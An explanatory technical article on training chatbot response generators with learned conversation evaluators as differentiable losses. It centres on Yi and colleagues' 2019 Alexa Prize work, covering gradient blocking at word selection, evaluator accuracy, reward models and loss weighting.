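# Using learned conversation evaluators as differentiable training losses for chatbot response generators

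## Response generators, cross-entropy training and the step that blocks gradients

A response generator is the part of a chatbot that writes the next reply. Developers usually train it to reproduce the replies in a large collection of recorded conversations, and generators trained this way tend to write replies that are relevant but dull. One remedy is to train a second model, a conversation evaluator, on human ratings so that it can score a reply in its context. The score then becomes part of the generator's training loss, the number that training minimizes. *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators* (Yi, Goel and colleagues, 2019) presents this method with data from the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition in which university teams build chatbots that members of the public talk to and rate.

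The generator is hard to connect to the evaluator because it outputs words. Gradient-based training works only if a tiny change in the generator's parameters produces a tiny, measurable change in the loss, and words do not change by tiny amounts.

### How an encoder-decoder generator produces a reply

Yi and colleagues used an encoder-decoder network. The encoder turns the conversation so far into a series of vectors, from which the decoder produces the reply one word at a time. López Zorrilla, deVelasco Vázquez and Torres describe a typical dialogue network of this type in detail in *A Differentiable Generative Adversarial Network for Open Domain Dialogue*.

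The network has a fixed vocabulary, which in both papers is the 30,000 most frequent words. Each word has a number that picks out one row of a large table, and that row is a vector called the word's embedding. López Zorrilla and colleagues use embeddings of 300 numbers. Training adjusts the embeddings until words with similar uses have similar ones. The encoder processes the embeddings of the context in order, updating an internal state and outputting one vector at each word. In Yi and colleagues' generator, the context is the user's previous utterance, the chatbot's answer to it and the user's current utterance, with a marker between turns.

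The decoder has an internal state of its own. At each position it combines that state with the embedding of the previous word and with a weighted average of the encoder's vectors. (The network computes the weights afresh at every position, a mechanism that researchers call attention.) The result is one raw score for every word in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the raw scores *f* into probabilities:

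pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Suppose the vocabulary had only three words, "jazz", "chess" and "rain", with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. They add up to 1, and each changes smoothly when any raw score changes.

The last step is to choose a word. The simplest rule is argmax, which takes the most probable word, here "jazz". The embedding of "jazz" goes back into the decoder as input for the next position, and the cycle repeats until the decoder produces an end-of-reply marker. Many systems instead use beam search, which carries several partial replies forward and compares the probabilities of the whole strings.

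### Cross-entropy loss and teacher forcing

Each training example pairs a context *c* with a reference reply, the reply that actually followed in the recorded conversation. The cross-entropy loss is the negative log-probability that the generator gives to the words of that reply:

L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, c)

*From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a plain-language guide to language models, describes cross-entropy as how "surprised" the model is by the actual next word. If the reference reply is "I like chess" and the generator gives "I" a probability of 0.5, "like" 0.4 and "chess" 0.245, the negative natural logs of these probabilities are 0.69, 0.92 and 1.41, and they add up to a loss of 3.02. If an update raises the probability of "chess" to 0.5, the loss falls to 2.30. López Zorrilla and colleagues also divide the loss by the length of the reply, which would turn 3.02 into about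 1.01 per word.

The earlier words in the formula come from the reference reply. During training, the decoder receives them as input regardless of what it would have chosen itself. This is called teacher forcing. If the reference reply starts with "I" and the generator would have chosen "We", the decoder still receives "I" when predicting the second word. In use, there is no reference reply, so the decoder continues from its own words. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called this discrepancy exposure bias and warned that early mistakes accumulate. It is less clear how much this hurts a chatbot. López Zorrilla and colleagues tried scheduled sampling, which mixes the generator's own predictions into the training input, and found no improvement.

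More importantly here, the loss at each position depends only on the probability of the reference word. In the example, the loss at the third position is the same whether the remaining 0.755 of probability all goes to "jazz", which makes a good reply, or all to "rain", which makes an odd one. Ranzato and colleagues observe that such training teaches a network to predict the next word "without considering the whole sequence". *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early paper on training language models with human preferences, adds that maximising the likelihood of human text does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones.

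### Why the safe reply comes out on top

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained an encoder-decoder on 20 million pairs of consecutive lines from film subtitles. When the input was "what is your name?", the model's top reply was "I don't know", with an average log-likelihood of −0.91. "My name is Robert" was well down the list of candidates, at −1.55. The generator falls back on replies that would fit almost any input, which researchers call the generic response problem.

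Part of the explanation is frequency. Li and colleagues found the words "I don't know" in 0.45% of their training sentences, a high rate for such a varied collection. As *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains, dull replies are much more alike than interesting ones. For example, 100 people in the training data might answer the same question, ten of them with "I don't know" and the other ninety with ninety different specific replies. The generator with the lowest possible cross-entropy matches those frequencies, so it gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.10 and each specific reply 0.01. A search for the most probable reply will then return "I don't know" every time, although nine in ten people said something more interesting.

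Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, tested whether such replies arise because one input has many plausible replies. They trained the same architecture on film dialogue and on English-to-German translation, where the source sentence mostly determines the meaning of the output. The dialogue model's replies averaged 81% of the length of the reference replies, against 99% for translation. That comparison alone proves little, because the datasets differed greatly in size (221,000 samples against 5.8 million). They got better evidence by shuffling part of the translation data so that source sentences no longer matched their targets, changing nothing else. With more shuffling, the translations became shorter and their words more common.

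However, partial shuffling had only a modest effect on length. Output was still at 93% of reference length with three quarters of the data shuffled, and dropped to 74% only when all of it was shuffled and the source sentence carried no information about the target. Real dialogue is less random than that, so Wei and colleagues describe the mismatch as one of several possible causes.

Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2015), in *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models*, had suggested several more explanations for generic replies. Their training data may have been too scarce, and the context (two utterances) too short. Cross-entropy also weights every token equally, so the punctuation marks and pronouns that made up most of their film scripts dominated the gradient. Most replies were generic when they used beam search to find the most probable one,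 but the problem did not occur when they sampled words from the softmax probabilities, which complicates the case against the loss. The sampled replies contained many topic-specific words and often stayed on the subject.

This is consistent with the example of the 100 people, since random draws from that generator would give a specific reply nine times in ten. So the rule for choosing words is partly responsible. But Barolo notes that improbable words, though individually rare, are so numerous that unrestricted sampling picks them often enough to make text incoherent.

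Li and colleagues used the probabilities themselves to discourage generic replies. One version of their method generates a long list of candidates and reranks them, favouring replies from which a second model could guess the user's message. "I don't know" scores poorly because it could follow almost anything. On Twitter data, the ratio of distinct word pairs to generated words rose from 0.107 to 0.270. The method rewards replies that are specific to their input. Specificity is a useful stand-in for quality, but it is still a matter of word statistics, and a highly specific reply can be rude, confused or false.

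### A learned judge, and where the gradient stops

According to Yi and colleagues, a generator that learns only by maximising likelihood has no clear signal of how well the conversation is going. People can judge whether a reply makes sense and is interesting, but they cannot rate every reply the generator produces during training, so a model that has learned to predict their ratings does this instead. Yi and colleagues' evaluator predicts the answers to four yes-or-no questions about a reply and adds up the four results. The obvious plan is to connect this evaluator to the generator's output and adjust the generator's parameters to raise the evaluator's score.

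The adjustment requires backpropagation. A neural network is a chain of functions, and by the chain rule its derivative is the product of their derivatives. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (Niculae, Corro and colleagues, 2023) describes backpropagation as applying those derivatives in the reverse order of the computation, from the final score back to the parameters. The result shows which way to adjust each parameter. If the whole signal must pass through a function whose derivative is zero, the product is zero, and the parameters before that function do not change.

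For one position in the reply, the joined chain runs as follows:

parameters → raw scores → softmax probabilities → chosen word → embedding → evaluator → score

López Zorrilla and colleagues used the same arrangement, with a judging network that estimated whether a machine or a person had written the reply. They examined the steps connecting the generator to the judging network and found that only argmax, which turns a set of probabilities into a single word, blocks gradients. Softmax is differentiable, and so is everything inside the judging network once a word has become an embedding.

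The three-word vocabulary shows why. The generator has written "I like", and its raw scores for the next word are again 2 for "jazz", 1 for "chess" and 0 for "rain", so argmax picks "jazz". Suppose the evaluator would give "I like jazz" 2.9 out of 4 and "I like chess" 3.1, so training ought to move the generator towards "chess". Raising the raw score of "chess" from 1 to 1.1 increases its probability from 0.245 to 0.264, but argmax still picks "jazz", so the evaluator score stays at 2.9. The word changes only when the raw score of "chess" passes 2, and the evaluator score then jumps to 3.1. The evaluator score is therefore a step function of the raw score of "chess". Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the step, where it does not exist.

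Niculae and colleagues work through the same case with two options and conclude that the zero derivative rules out "any learning with gradient backpropagation". Sampling the word instead of taking the argmax does not help. The derivative of the chosen word is zero almost everywhere for argmax and undefined for sampling (*Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator*, 2024).

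Cross-entropy training avoids this problem because it does not need the generator to choose a word. Teacher forcing supplies the decoder's inputs, and the loss uses the softmax probability of the reference word directly. If the reference word is "chess", which has probability 0.245, the derivative of the loss with respect to its raw score is 0.245 − 1, or −0.755, so gradient descent raises that score. The evaluator, however, takes as input a finished reply made of definite words.

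Averaging the evaluator's score over every possible reply, weighted by each reply's probability, would avoid the step because this average changes smoothly with the parameters. But a vocabulary of 30,000 words allows about 6 × 10⁴⁴ ten-word replies, far too many to score. Practical methods estimate the average from a few sampled replies or change what the generator passes to the evaluator. Yi and colleagues did the latter by replacing the embedding of one chosen word with an average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary, weighted by the softmax probabilities.

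### The same obstacle in present-day chatbots

Most chatbots no longer use encoder-decoders. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, describe a shift to decoder-only language models, which process the context and the reply as one sequence in a single module. They attribute the shift mostly to the success of OpenAI's GPT models, not to any lack of capability in the older design. When they compared the two designs at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters, encoder-decoders did about as well as decoder-only models after instruction tuning (further training on examples of tasks with instructions). Vocabularies now typically hold 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, many of them fragments of words. But a decoder-only model still computes a softmax over its vocabulary, picks a token and feeds it back in.

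The evaluator also has a modern counterpart, the reward model, which is a language model fine-tuned to give a reply a single score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes the usual method, in which developers collect people's choices between pairs of outputs and then train the reward model to predict those choices.

In work from the past two years, sampling discrete tokens still blocks the gradient. *NeuroMAS* (2026), which jointly trains systems of several language models, rewards correct final answers and notes that "the reward cannot be differentiated through the sampled tokens". Its reward is a pass-or-fail check, which would have no useful gradient anyway. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to the 2019 arrangement. Its judge model, which estimates the probability that a language model's output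 is safe, is differentiable, but the discrete tokens between the two models block the gradient. *Test-Time Anchoring for Discrete Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2025) applies a reward model to a diffusion language model, which predicts every position in the text together instead of writing from left to right. The sampling step still prevents the reward signal from passing directly back to the generator.

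## How a conversation evaluator is built and how well it agrees with people

Raising an evaluator's score improves a chatbot only if people also prefer the higher-scoring replies. How often they do depends on the ratings the evaluator learned from and the information it receives about each reply. The evaluator that Yi and colleagues built is small by today's standards, but later evaluators do the same basic job.

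### Four questions about each reply

Yi and colleagues sampled more than 15,000 Alexa Prize conversations (about 160,000 turns), each between a user and a randomly selected chatbot. They paid annotators on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to judge the chatbots' replies. The annotators saw the conversation up to each reply and answered yes or no to four statements.

The first statement was that the reply is comprehensible, meaning that it makes sense after the user's words and has correct syntax. The second was that it is on topic. A reply counted as interesting if it contained new and relevant information, such as an extra fact about a baseball player the user had mentioned. The last statement was "I want to continue the conversation", and the answer was meant to be yes if the reply left a natural way to go on, for example by asking a question.

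Yi and colleagues wanted to measure coherence and engagement, but annotators took too long to answer direct questions about them, so the first two answers stand in for coherence and the last two for engagement. A generic response like "I don't know" is comprehensible and suits many topics, so training has to discourage it mainly through the engagement questions.

### From a conversation to a score

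The evaluator first uses a one-layer Transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) to turn each sentence into a single vector, called a sentence embedding. Yi and colleagues trained this Transformer beforehand on casual conversations. An LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory that it updates at each step, then processes the embeddings of the past five turns. Its final state represents the context.

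The evaluator also receives several hand-crafted features:

- the dialogue act of each turn, such as a question or a statement, as predicted by a separate model
- an entity grid, which records how the dialogue acts and the things under discussion change from turn to turn
- the overlap between the names in the user's utterance and those in the reply
- the topic, chosen from 26 categories such as sports and movies
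- the similarity between the embeddings of the user's utterance and the reply
- the length of both in tokens.

A three-layer feedforward network combines these inputs and produces four probabilities, one for a "yes" to each statement. Yi and colleagues found that training the four classifiers jointly worked better than training them separately, probably because the questions are closely related. The evaluator score is the sum of the four probabilities, so it ranges from 0 to 4.

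### Why 83% accuracy can mean very little

The table compares the evaluator's accuracy with that of a rule that always gives the more common answer. The last two columns show two kinds of correlation, which are more informative than accuracy.

| Statement | Share of "yes" labels | Accuracy of the trivial rule | Accuracy of the evaluator | Matthews correlation | Pearson correlation with 1-to-5 ratings |
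|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| On topic | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Interesting | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Want to continue | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The evaluator is right 83% of the time about whether a reply is "interesting". A program that always said "no" would be right slightly more often, because annotators answered "no" for 84% of replies, but it would never identify an interesting reply.

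The Matthews correlation coefficient corrects for this. It uses all four possible outcomes: true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect classifier has a Matthews correlation of 1, and random guessing scores about 0. A classifier that always predicts "no" has no true or false positives, so the formula gives 0 divided by 0, which by convention counts as 0. Suppose 160 of 1,000 replies are interesting. An evaluator that correctly flags 15 of them, fewer than one in ten, and wrongly flags 25 dull ones has an accuracy of 83% and a Matthews correlation of 0.12, the same as the reported figures.

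Much of the evaluator's accuracy came from the hand-crafted features. With sentence embeddings alone, the Matthews correlation was 0 for "interesting" and about 0.18 for "comprehensible". Adding the features raised the correlation for "comprehensible" to about 0.37. However, when Yi and colleagues later connected the evaluator to the generator, they held the context and these features fixed, so no gradient reaches the generator through them.

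For the Pearson correlations, annotators rated 2,000 utterances from 1 to 5 for how coherent and engaging they were. A Pearson correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers lie on a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The results ranged from 0.2 for "comprehensible" to 0.4 for "on topic". Yi and colleagues call these correlations moderate to high, which is generous, because squaring them shows that each classifier accounts for only 4% to 16% of the variation in the ratings. They tested the four classifiers separately and did not test the sum that the generator is trained to raise.

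The result for "interesting" is somewhat better than its Matthews correlation suggests, because the score uses the probability of a "yes" rather than the final verdict. A reply that moves from 0.05 to 0.30 scores higher even though the verdict is still "no". A correlation of 0.25 shows that these probabilities contain some information, but they are still a weak signal of whether a reply is interesting, the quality that generic replies most obviously lack.

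### Evaluators that need less from people

Collecting 160,000 judgments is expensive, and the other evaluators of this period differ mostly in how much human input they need. An early one, ADEM, needs both human ratings and a reference reply. To build it, Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, collected 4,104 human scores for replies to Twitter conversations. The replies came from two systems that retrieve existing text, one neural generator and people. ADEM converts the context, the reference reply and the candidate reply into vectors **c**, **r** and **r̂**, and computes

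score = (**c**ᵀM**r̂** + **r**ᵀN**r̂** − α) / β

The matrices M and N are learned, and the constants α and β bring the initial scores into the range from 1 to 5. The first term measures how well the candidate fits the context, and the second measures how close it is to the reference. On test replies, ADEM's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.44 with human scores, compared with 0.12 for BLEU-2, a traditional measure that counts words and word pairs shared with the reference.

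ADEM is differentiable from end to end, so it could serve as a training loss. It needs a reference reply, so it can't be used in live conversation, but every training example has one. Part of its score would then reward similarity to the reference, as cross-entropy already does, though ADEM compares meaning rather than exact words. A version without the reference term still reached a correlation of 0.36 with human scores. A more serious drawback is that Lowe and colleagues asked people only how appropriate each reply was. They warn that people often rate generic replies as highly appropriate, and that a model trained on those ratings will do the same.

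*RUBER* (Tao, Mou and colleagues, 2018) combines two scorers, neither of which needs human ratings for training. One compares the reply's word embeddings with those of the reference. The other is a neural network trained on 1.4 million pairs of messages and replies from a Chinese forum. It learns to score the real reply higher than one drawn at random from elsewhere in the data, a method called negative sampling. The combined score had a Pearson correlation of about 0.45 with the ratings of nine volunteers. The volunteers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.47 to 0.49 on average, so RUBER was close to the level of a single person. On a different dataset, its correlation fell to between 0.36 and 0.39, while the volunteers' stayed at 0.49.

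Evaluators that also need no reference reply followed in 2020. *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) starts from RoBERTa, a language model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. One part of USR measures how natural a reply is by hiding each word in turn and adding up the log-probabilities that RoBERTa gives to the missing words. Another part estimates the probability that the reply really followed this context and was not picked at random. This probability tends towards 0.5 for generic replies, which could follow almost any context. USR still depends partly on human ratings, because Mehri and Eskenazi used them to fit the weights for combining the parts. Its correlation with human ratings of overall quality was 0.42 on one dataset and 0.47 on another.

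*Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2020) presents MAUDE, a network trained to score real replies near 1 and damaged or misplaced ones near 0. The damaged replies were real ones with words shuffled, dropped or repeated, and the misplaced ones came from other conversations. Across eight qualities, MAUDE's average correlation with human ratings was 0.24, with 0.73 for inquisitiveness but about zero for avoiding repetition. Sinha and colleagues suggest using MAUDE to train generators because it gives a continuous score at every turn.

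| Evaluator | Human ratings needed for training | Reference reply needed | Correlation with people | Use as a differentiable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa Prize evaluator | Yes | No | 0.2 to 0.4 | Yes, through the reply's embeddings |
| ADEM | Yes | Yes | 0.44 | Yes, on recorded conversations |
| RUBER | No | Yes, for one of its two scorers | 0.45 | Yes in principle, on recorded conversations |
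| USR | Only to weight its parts | No | 0.42 to 0.47 | The second part, yes; the hidden-word part expects definite words |
| MAUDE | No | No | 0.24 | Yes |

These correlations come from datasets with different questions and rating scales, so they can't be used to rank the evaluators. *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues, 2022) gives a fairer comparison of USR and MAUDE, because it tested both on the same replies before trying to make them fail. USR's correlations were 0.56 to 0.59 on three datasets, partly because the researchers gave it more of the conversation as context, while MAUDE's ranged from 0.09 to 0.36.

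Agreement among human annotators, which limits how well an evaluator can be expected to match them, also varies between studies. Mehri and Eskenazi's annotators were dialogue researchers who discussed the instructions after a trial round. Their ratings of overall quality correlated with one another at 0.66 to 0.72, far above those of Tao and colleagues' volunteers. An evaluator that correlates with human ratings at 0.45 is therefore near the limit for the volunteers but well below it for the researchers.

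Correlations can also look much higher when researchers average each chatbot's scores before comparing them with human ratings. ADEM's rose from 0.44 to 0.95 and USR's rose to 1.0, because errors on individual replies cancel out. Averaged scores are useful for deciding which of several chatbots is best, but a training loss acts on one reply at a time, so the lower correlations are the relevant ones.

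### Reward models and language-model judges

Because reward models usually learn from choices between pairs of replies, annotators do not have to agree on what a "3" means. In the standard approach, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe it, the model gives the two replies scalar scores r₁ and r₂, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns these into the probability that the first reply wins:

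P(first reply wins) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

This is a softmax over two options. Training minimises the negative log of the probability given to the chosen reply. If the chosen reply scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the scores reversed, the loss would be 1.31. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, because it depends only on their difference. A reward model's scores therefore have no natural zero and no upper limit, unlike a sum of four probabilities, which cannot exceed 4.

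Reward models do well on many benchmarks but are less good at predicting what real users prefer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared eight earlier open reward models on several tests. These models picked the better reply 89% to 95% of the time on RewardBench, a popular benchmark, but only 59% to 64% of the time on a collection of real human preferences, where guessing gives 50%. A new 8-billion-parameter model from Liu and colleagues reached 70.6% on the same collection. *DualEval* (2026) tested reward models on pairs with a clear human winner. A public model agreed with people in 57% to 71% of cases, depending on the subject, and a proprietary one in 72% to 88%.

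People do not always agree with each other either. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), pairs of experts comparing research reports made the same choice 71.4% of the time. People also change their own judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply in 68% of them.

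A model trained on such choices can exceed the 71.4% that the expert study calls a "practical upper bound". If 80% of people prefer reply A, two random people agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a model that always picks A agrees with a random person 80% of the time. An accuracy of 70% is therefore respectable but leaves room for improvement.

The other modern design is a language-model judge, a general-purpose model prompted to grade a reply or pick the better of two, with no training on ratings. Small judges have done poorly on whole conversations. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for evaluators based on open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The best entry was the organisers' baseline, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a simple prompt. Its rank correlation with students' ratings averaged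 0.17 over ten qualities and was 0.38 for overall quality.

Larger and newer judges agree with people much more closely. *MultiTalk* (2026) compared two of them with human raters on 100 conversations from five speech systems. Gemma-4-31B had rank correlations with the raters of 0.84 or more on every group of measures, and Qwen3.5-27B had 0.73 to 0.77. Some of this agreement may come from differences in quality between the five systems, which are easier to detect than differences between two replies from one system. *ProcessPrefBench* (2026) used a stricter measure, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Two people judging whether answers respected a user's preferences had a kappa of 0.72 with each other, but only 0.52 and 0.53 with the judge.

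A reward model is a more natural differentiable loss than a judge because its output is already a number computed from embeddings. A judge outputs its verdict as text, which adds a second discrete step between the score and the generator. Developers can avoid this step by using the probability of a verdict such as "yes", but only if they have access to the model's internals. Many of the strongest judges are available only as paid services that return text.

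### Agreement on existing replies

All these figures come from replies that people or existing systems had already written. They don't measure how well the evaluator judges the different replies a generator starts to write when it trains against that evaluator.

In an early test of this, Lowe and colleagues retrained ADEM four times, each time leaving out the replies from one source and testing it on that source alone. The average Pearson correlation was 0.13, against 0.37 for the same four versions on the full test set. For one of the retrieval systems it was 0.03. Replies from a single source also vary less in quality, which by itself lowers a correlation, so unfamiliarity may explain only part of the drop. The competition that Mendonça and colleagues describe had a similar problem. Its test set included chatbots that were absent from the development data, and every evaluator ranked one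 of them, Mistral, much higher than people did.

Malik and colleagues tested reward models both on a fixed generator and on one whose replies changed during training. They first used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 replies from the fixed generator. Reward models with higher benchmark scores picked better replies, with a correlation of 0.87. They then used 17 reward models to train a generator by policy gradient, and benchmark scores predicted the results poorly. Reward models with scores anywhere from 50 to 69 gave similarly good results if they had the same base model as the generator and similar training prompts. Some of the top-scoring models did not match the generator in this way, and training against them often failed to improve it at all.

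## Adding the evaluator score to the cross-entropy loss

Cross-entropy training needs a recorded reply to imitate, but an evaluator can also score new replies. Yi and colleagues combine the two in one loss, so the generator keeps learning from recorded replies while moving towards replies with higher evaluator scores. The balance depends on a weight that the developer chooses and, less obviously, on how close the evaluator's probabilities already are to 0 or 1.

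### The combined loss

For a context *c* and a reference reply made of the words w₁, w₂ and so on, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log q(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, c) − λ · E

Here q is the generator's softmax probability, so the sum is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. E is the evaluator score of the generator's output in that context, and λ is the evaluator weight. Training minimises L, and the evaluator term is subtracted, so a higher evaluator score lowers L.

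Suppose the cross-entropy loss on the reference reply "I like chess" is 3.02, the evaluator score is 2.95 and λ is 10. Then L is 3.02 − 29.5, or −26.48. A negative loss is harmless, because only changes in the loss affect training. Now suppose an update raises the evaluator score to 3.00 but makes the reference reply less likely, raising the cross-entropy loss to 3.32. L falls to −26.68, so training favours the update.

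The equation in the paper lacks the minus sign before the sum. Minimising it as printed would drive the probabilities of the reference words towards zero. Since Yi and colleagues write that they minimise cross-entropy, the omission is almost certainly a misprint.

Their definition of the evaluator score as the "sum of softmax outputs of all 4 models" also needs interpretation. A softmax over "yes" and "no" has two outputs that always add up to 1, so adding all eight outputs would give 4 for every reply, and a constant has zero gradient. The score must therefore be the sum of the four "yes" probabilities. This is an inference, but it fits the paper's description of the evaluator's output as a vector of four numbers, one for each statement.

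### Three stages of training

The two models learn separately before the evaluator score enters the generator's loss.

1. Yi and colleagues first trained the generator on cross-entropy alone. They used about 4 million pairs of user utterances and chatbot replies from highly rated Alexa Prize conversations, 80% of them for training. The optimiser was Adam, which scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. They set the learning rate to 1e-4 and the batch size to 256, and stopped when the loss on the development data (examples held out for such decisions) had converged.
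2. They trained the evaluator on the annotated conversations and then froze it.
3. They fine-tuned the generator on the combined loss, again using Adam with a learning rate of 1e-4, but with batches of 16.

In each third-stage update, the generator computes softmax probabilities. The evaluator receives these as averaged word embeddings and returns four "yes" probabilities. Backpropagation then runs through the evaluator into the generator, but only the generator's parameters change. If the evaluator's parameters could change too, the quickest way to lower the loss would be to make it answer "yes" to everything.

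The smaller batch makes fine-tuning slow. One pass through the 3.2 million training pairs takes 12,500 updates with batches of 256 and 200,000 with batches of 16. Yi and colleagues skipped fine-tuning on a larger Reddit dataset because of the computation it would have required.

They do not report how long the third stage lasted, although its length affects how far the generator moves from its starting point. *BERTTune* (Jauregi Unanue, Parnell and Piccardi, 2021) similarly fine-tuned translation models against a frozen scorer. For German to English, the score on validation data peaked early in the second pass through the training data and was back at its starting level by the fourth. The loss had no cross-entropy term, so the decline might be slower with the combined loss.

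### What a weight of 10 means

With λ at 10, a rise of 0.1 in the evaluator score lowers the combined loss as much as a fall of 1 in the cross-entropy loss. Raising one classifier's score from 0.16 to 0.26 therefore offsets making the reference reply 2.7 times less likely. Spread over 23.2 tokens, the average length of the chatbots' replies, this is a drop of about 4% in each token's probability.

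This calculation assumes that the code sums the cross-entropy over the reply, as the equation does. If the code averaged over tokens instead, as is common, the same λ would count about 23 times as much. A weight of 10 therefore can't be reused in another system without checking how that system computes its loss.

Yi and colleagues chose the weight by grid search, which means training with several values and keeping the best. Their criterion was BLEU on the development data. BLEU, the measure of word overlap with a reference, was designed for machine translation. The version in their results, BLEU-4, is

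BLEU-4 = B × (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄)^(1/4)

P₁ is the share of the reply's single words that also occur in the reference, P₂ is the same share for two-word strings, and so on up to four words. B penalizes replies shorter than the reference. If the reference is "I like chess a lot" and the generator writes "I like jazz a lot", P₁ is 4/5 and P₂ is 2/4, but no three-word string matches, so BLEU-4 is zero. Researchers usually pool the counts over a whole test set, which avoids most zeros, but "jazz" still counts as a mismatch. *MPCEval* (2026) describes a real group discussion in which a coherent and fitting reply got a low BLEU score because it differed from the single reference.

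In tests on dialogue, BLEU has agreed poorly with human judgments. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) found very weak correlation, if any, between BLEU-4 and human ratings of chatbot replies. For conversational agents that help people analyse data, *Lexara-RF* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.18 for BLEU and 0.46 for BERTScore, which uses embeddings to compare the meanings of words. Yi and colleagues write that metrics like BLEU are not well suited to dialogue and that they report them for comparison with other work.

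Of the values tested, λ = 10 made the generator's replies most similar to the recorded ones, which came from other Alexa Prize chatbots rather than people. A search guided by human ratings of coherence and engagement might have picked a much larger or smaller weight. The paper also introduces the evaluator term partly because cross-entropy training does not optimise the final metric, "e.g., BLEU", even though the evaluator learned from yes-or-no judgments and has no direct connection to BLEU.

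Still, BLEU is a better criterion for choosing the weight than the evaluator score, because it is independent of the evaluator. Under the evaluator score, larger weights would nearly always score higher. Overlap with a reference is also more informative in some settings. *BLEUBERI* (2025) found BLEU surprisingly effective as a reward for training language models to follow instructions, with references written by other language models. BLEU combined with a reward model agreed with human preferences more often than either did alone, which gives some support for using imitation and a learned score together. But instructions probably allow fewer different good answers than small talk does.

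Developers of present-day language models also have to choose a weight when they add an imitation loss to a reward. They usually set it by rules of thumb, according to *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025). Chen and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems and gave equal weight to imitating worked solutions and to getting the answer right. These models earned less reward than models trained on the reward alone, so the two objectives can work against each other.

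A fixed weight also doesn't adjust as training progresses. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) instead weights an extra prediction loss by 1 − R/R_max, where R is the average reward on a group of attempts and R_max is the highest possible reward. The weight is 0.75 when the agent earns 25% of the maximum and 0.1 when it earns 90%. Yi and colleagues report only one value, 10.

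### Saturation: which classifier pushes hardest

Within the evaluator score, the four classifiers have equal weight but do not have equal influence. Each "yes" probability *s* depends on the difference *z* between the classifier's raw scores for "yes" and "no", which is called the logit:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and ds/dz = s(1 − s)

The derivative is largest, at 0.25, when *s* is 0.5, and it shrinks towards zero as *s* approaches 0 or 1. At *s* = 0.99 it is 0.0099, so a small change in the logit has about 1/25 of the effect on the score that it has at *s* = 0.5. Because of this effect, called saturation, a classifier gives the generator almost no gradient when its score is very close to 0 or 1.

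The table shows the derivative for each classifier when its probability equals the share of "yes" labels in the annotated data. The last two columns show what would happen if the score summed the log probabilities, where the derivative is 1 − s.

| Statement | Probability *s* | s(1 − s) | Share of the total | 1 − s | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible | 0.80 | 0.160 | 21% | 0.20 | 11% |
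| On topic | 0.45 | 0.248 | 33% | 0.55 | 29% |
| Interesting | 0.16 | 0.134 | 18% | 0.84 | 45% |
| Want to continue | 0.71 | 0.206 | 28% | 0.29 | 15% |

At these starting values, "on topic" has the most influence and "interesting" the least. This is partly fortunate, because "on topic" agreed best with human ratings and "interesting" was the least reliable in its yes-or-no classifications. But the evaluator is mainly supposed to solve the problem of dull replies, and "interesting" is the classifier that addresses it most directly. Raising λ does not increase its relative influence, because λ scales the influence of all four classifiers equally.

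The relative influence of the four classifiers changes as the generator improves. Suppose fine-tuning has raised their probabilities to 0.95, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.90, in the order of the table. The derivatives are then 0.048, 0.210, 0.240 and 0.090. The classifiers for "comprehensible" and "want to continue" contribute little because their probabilities are already close to 1. The classifier for "interesting", the least reliable of the four, now contributes the most, at 41% of the total.

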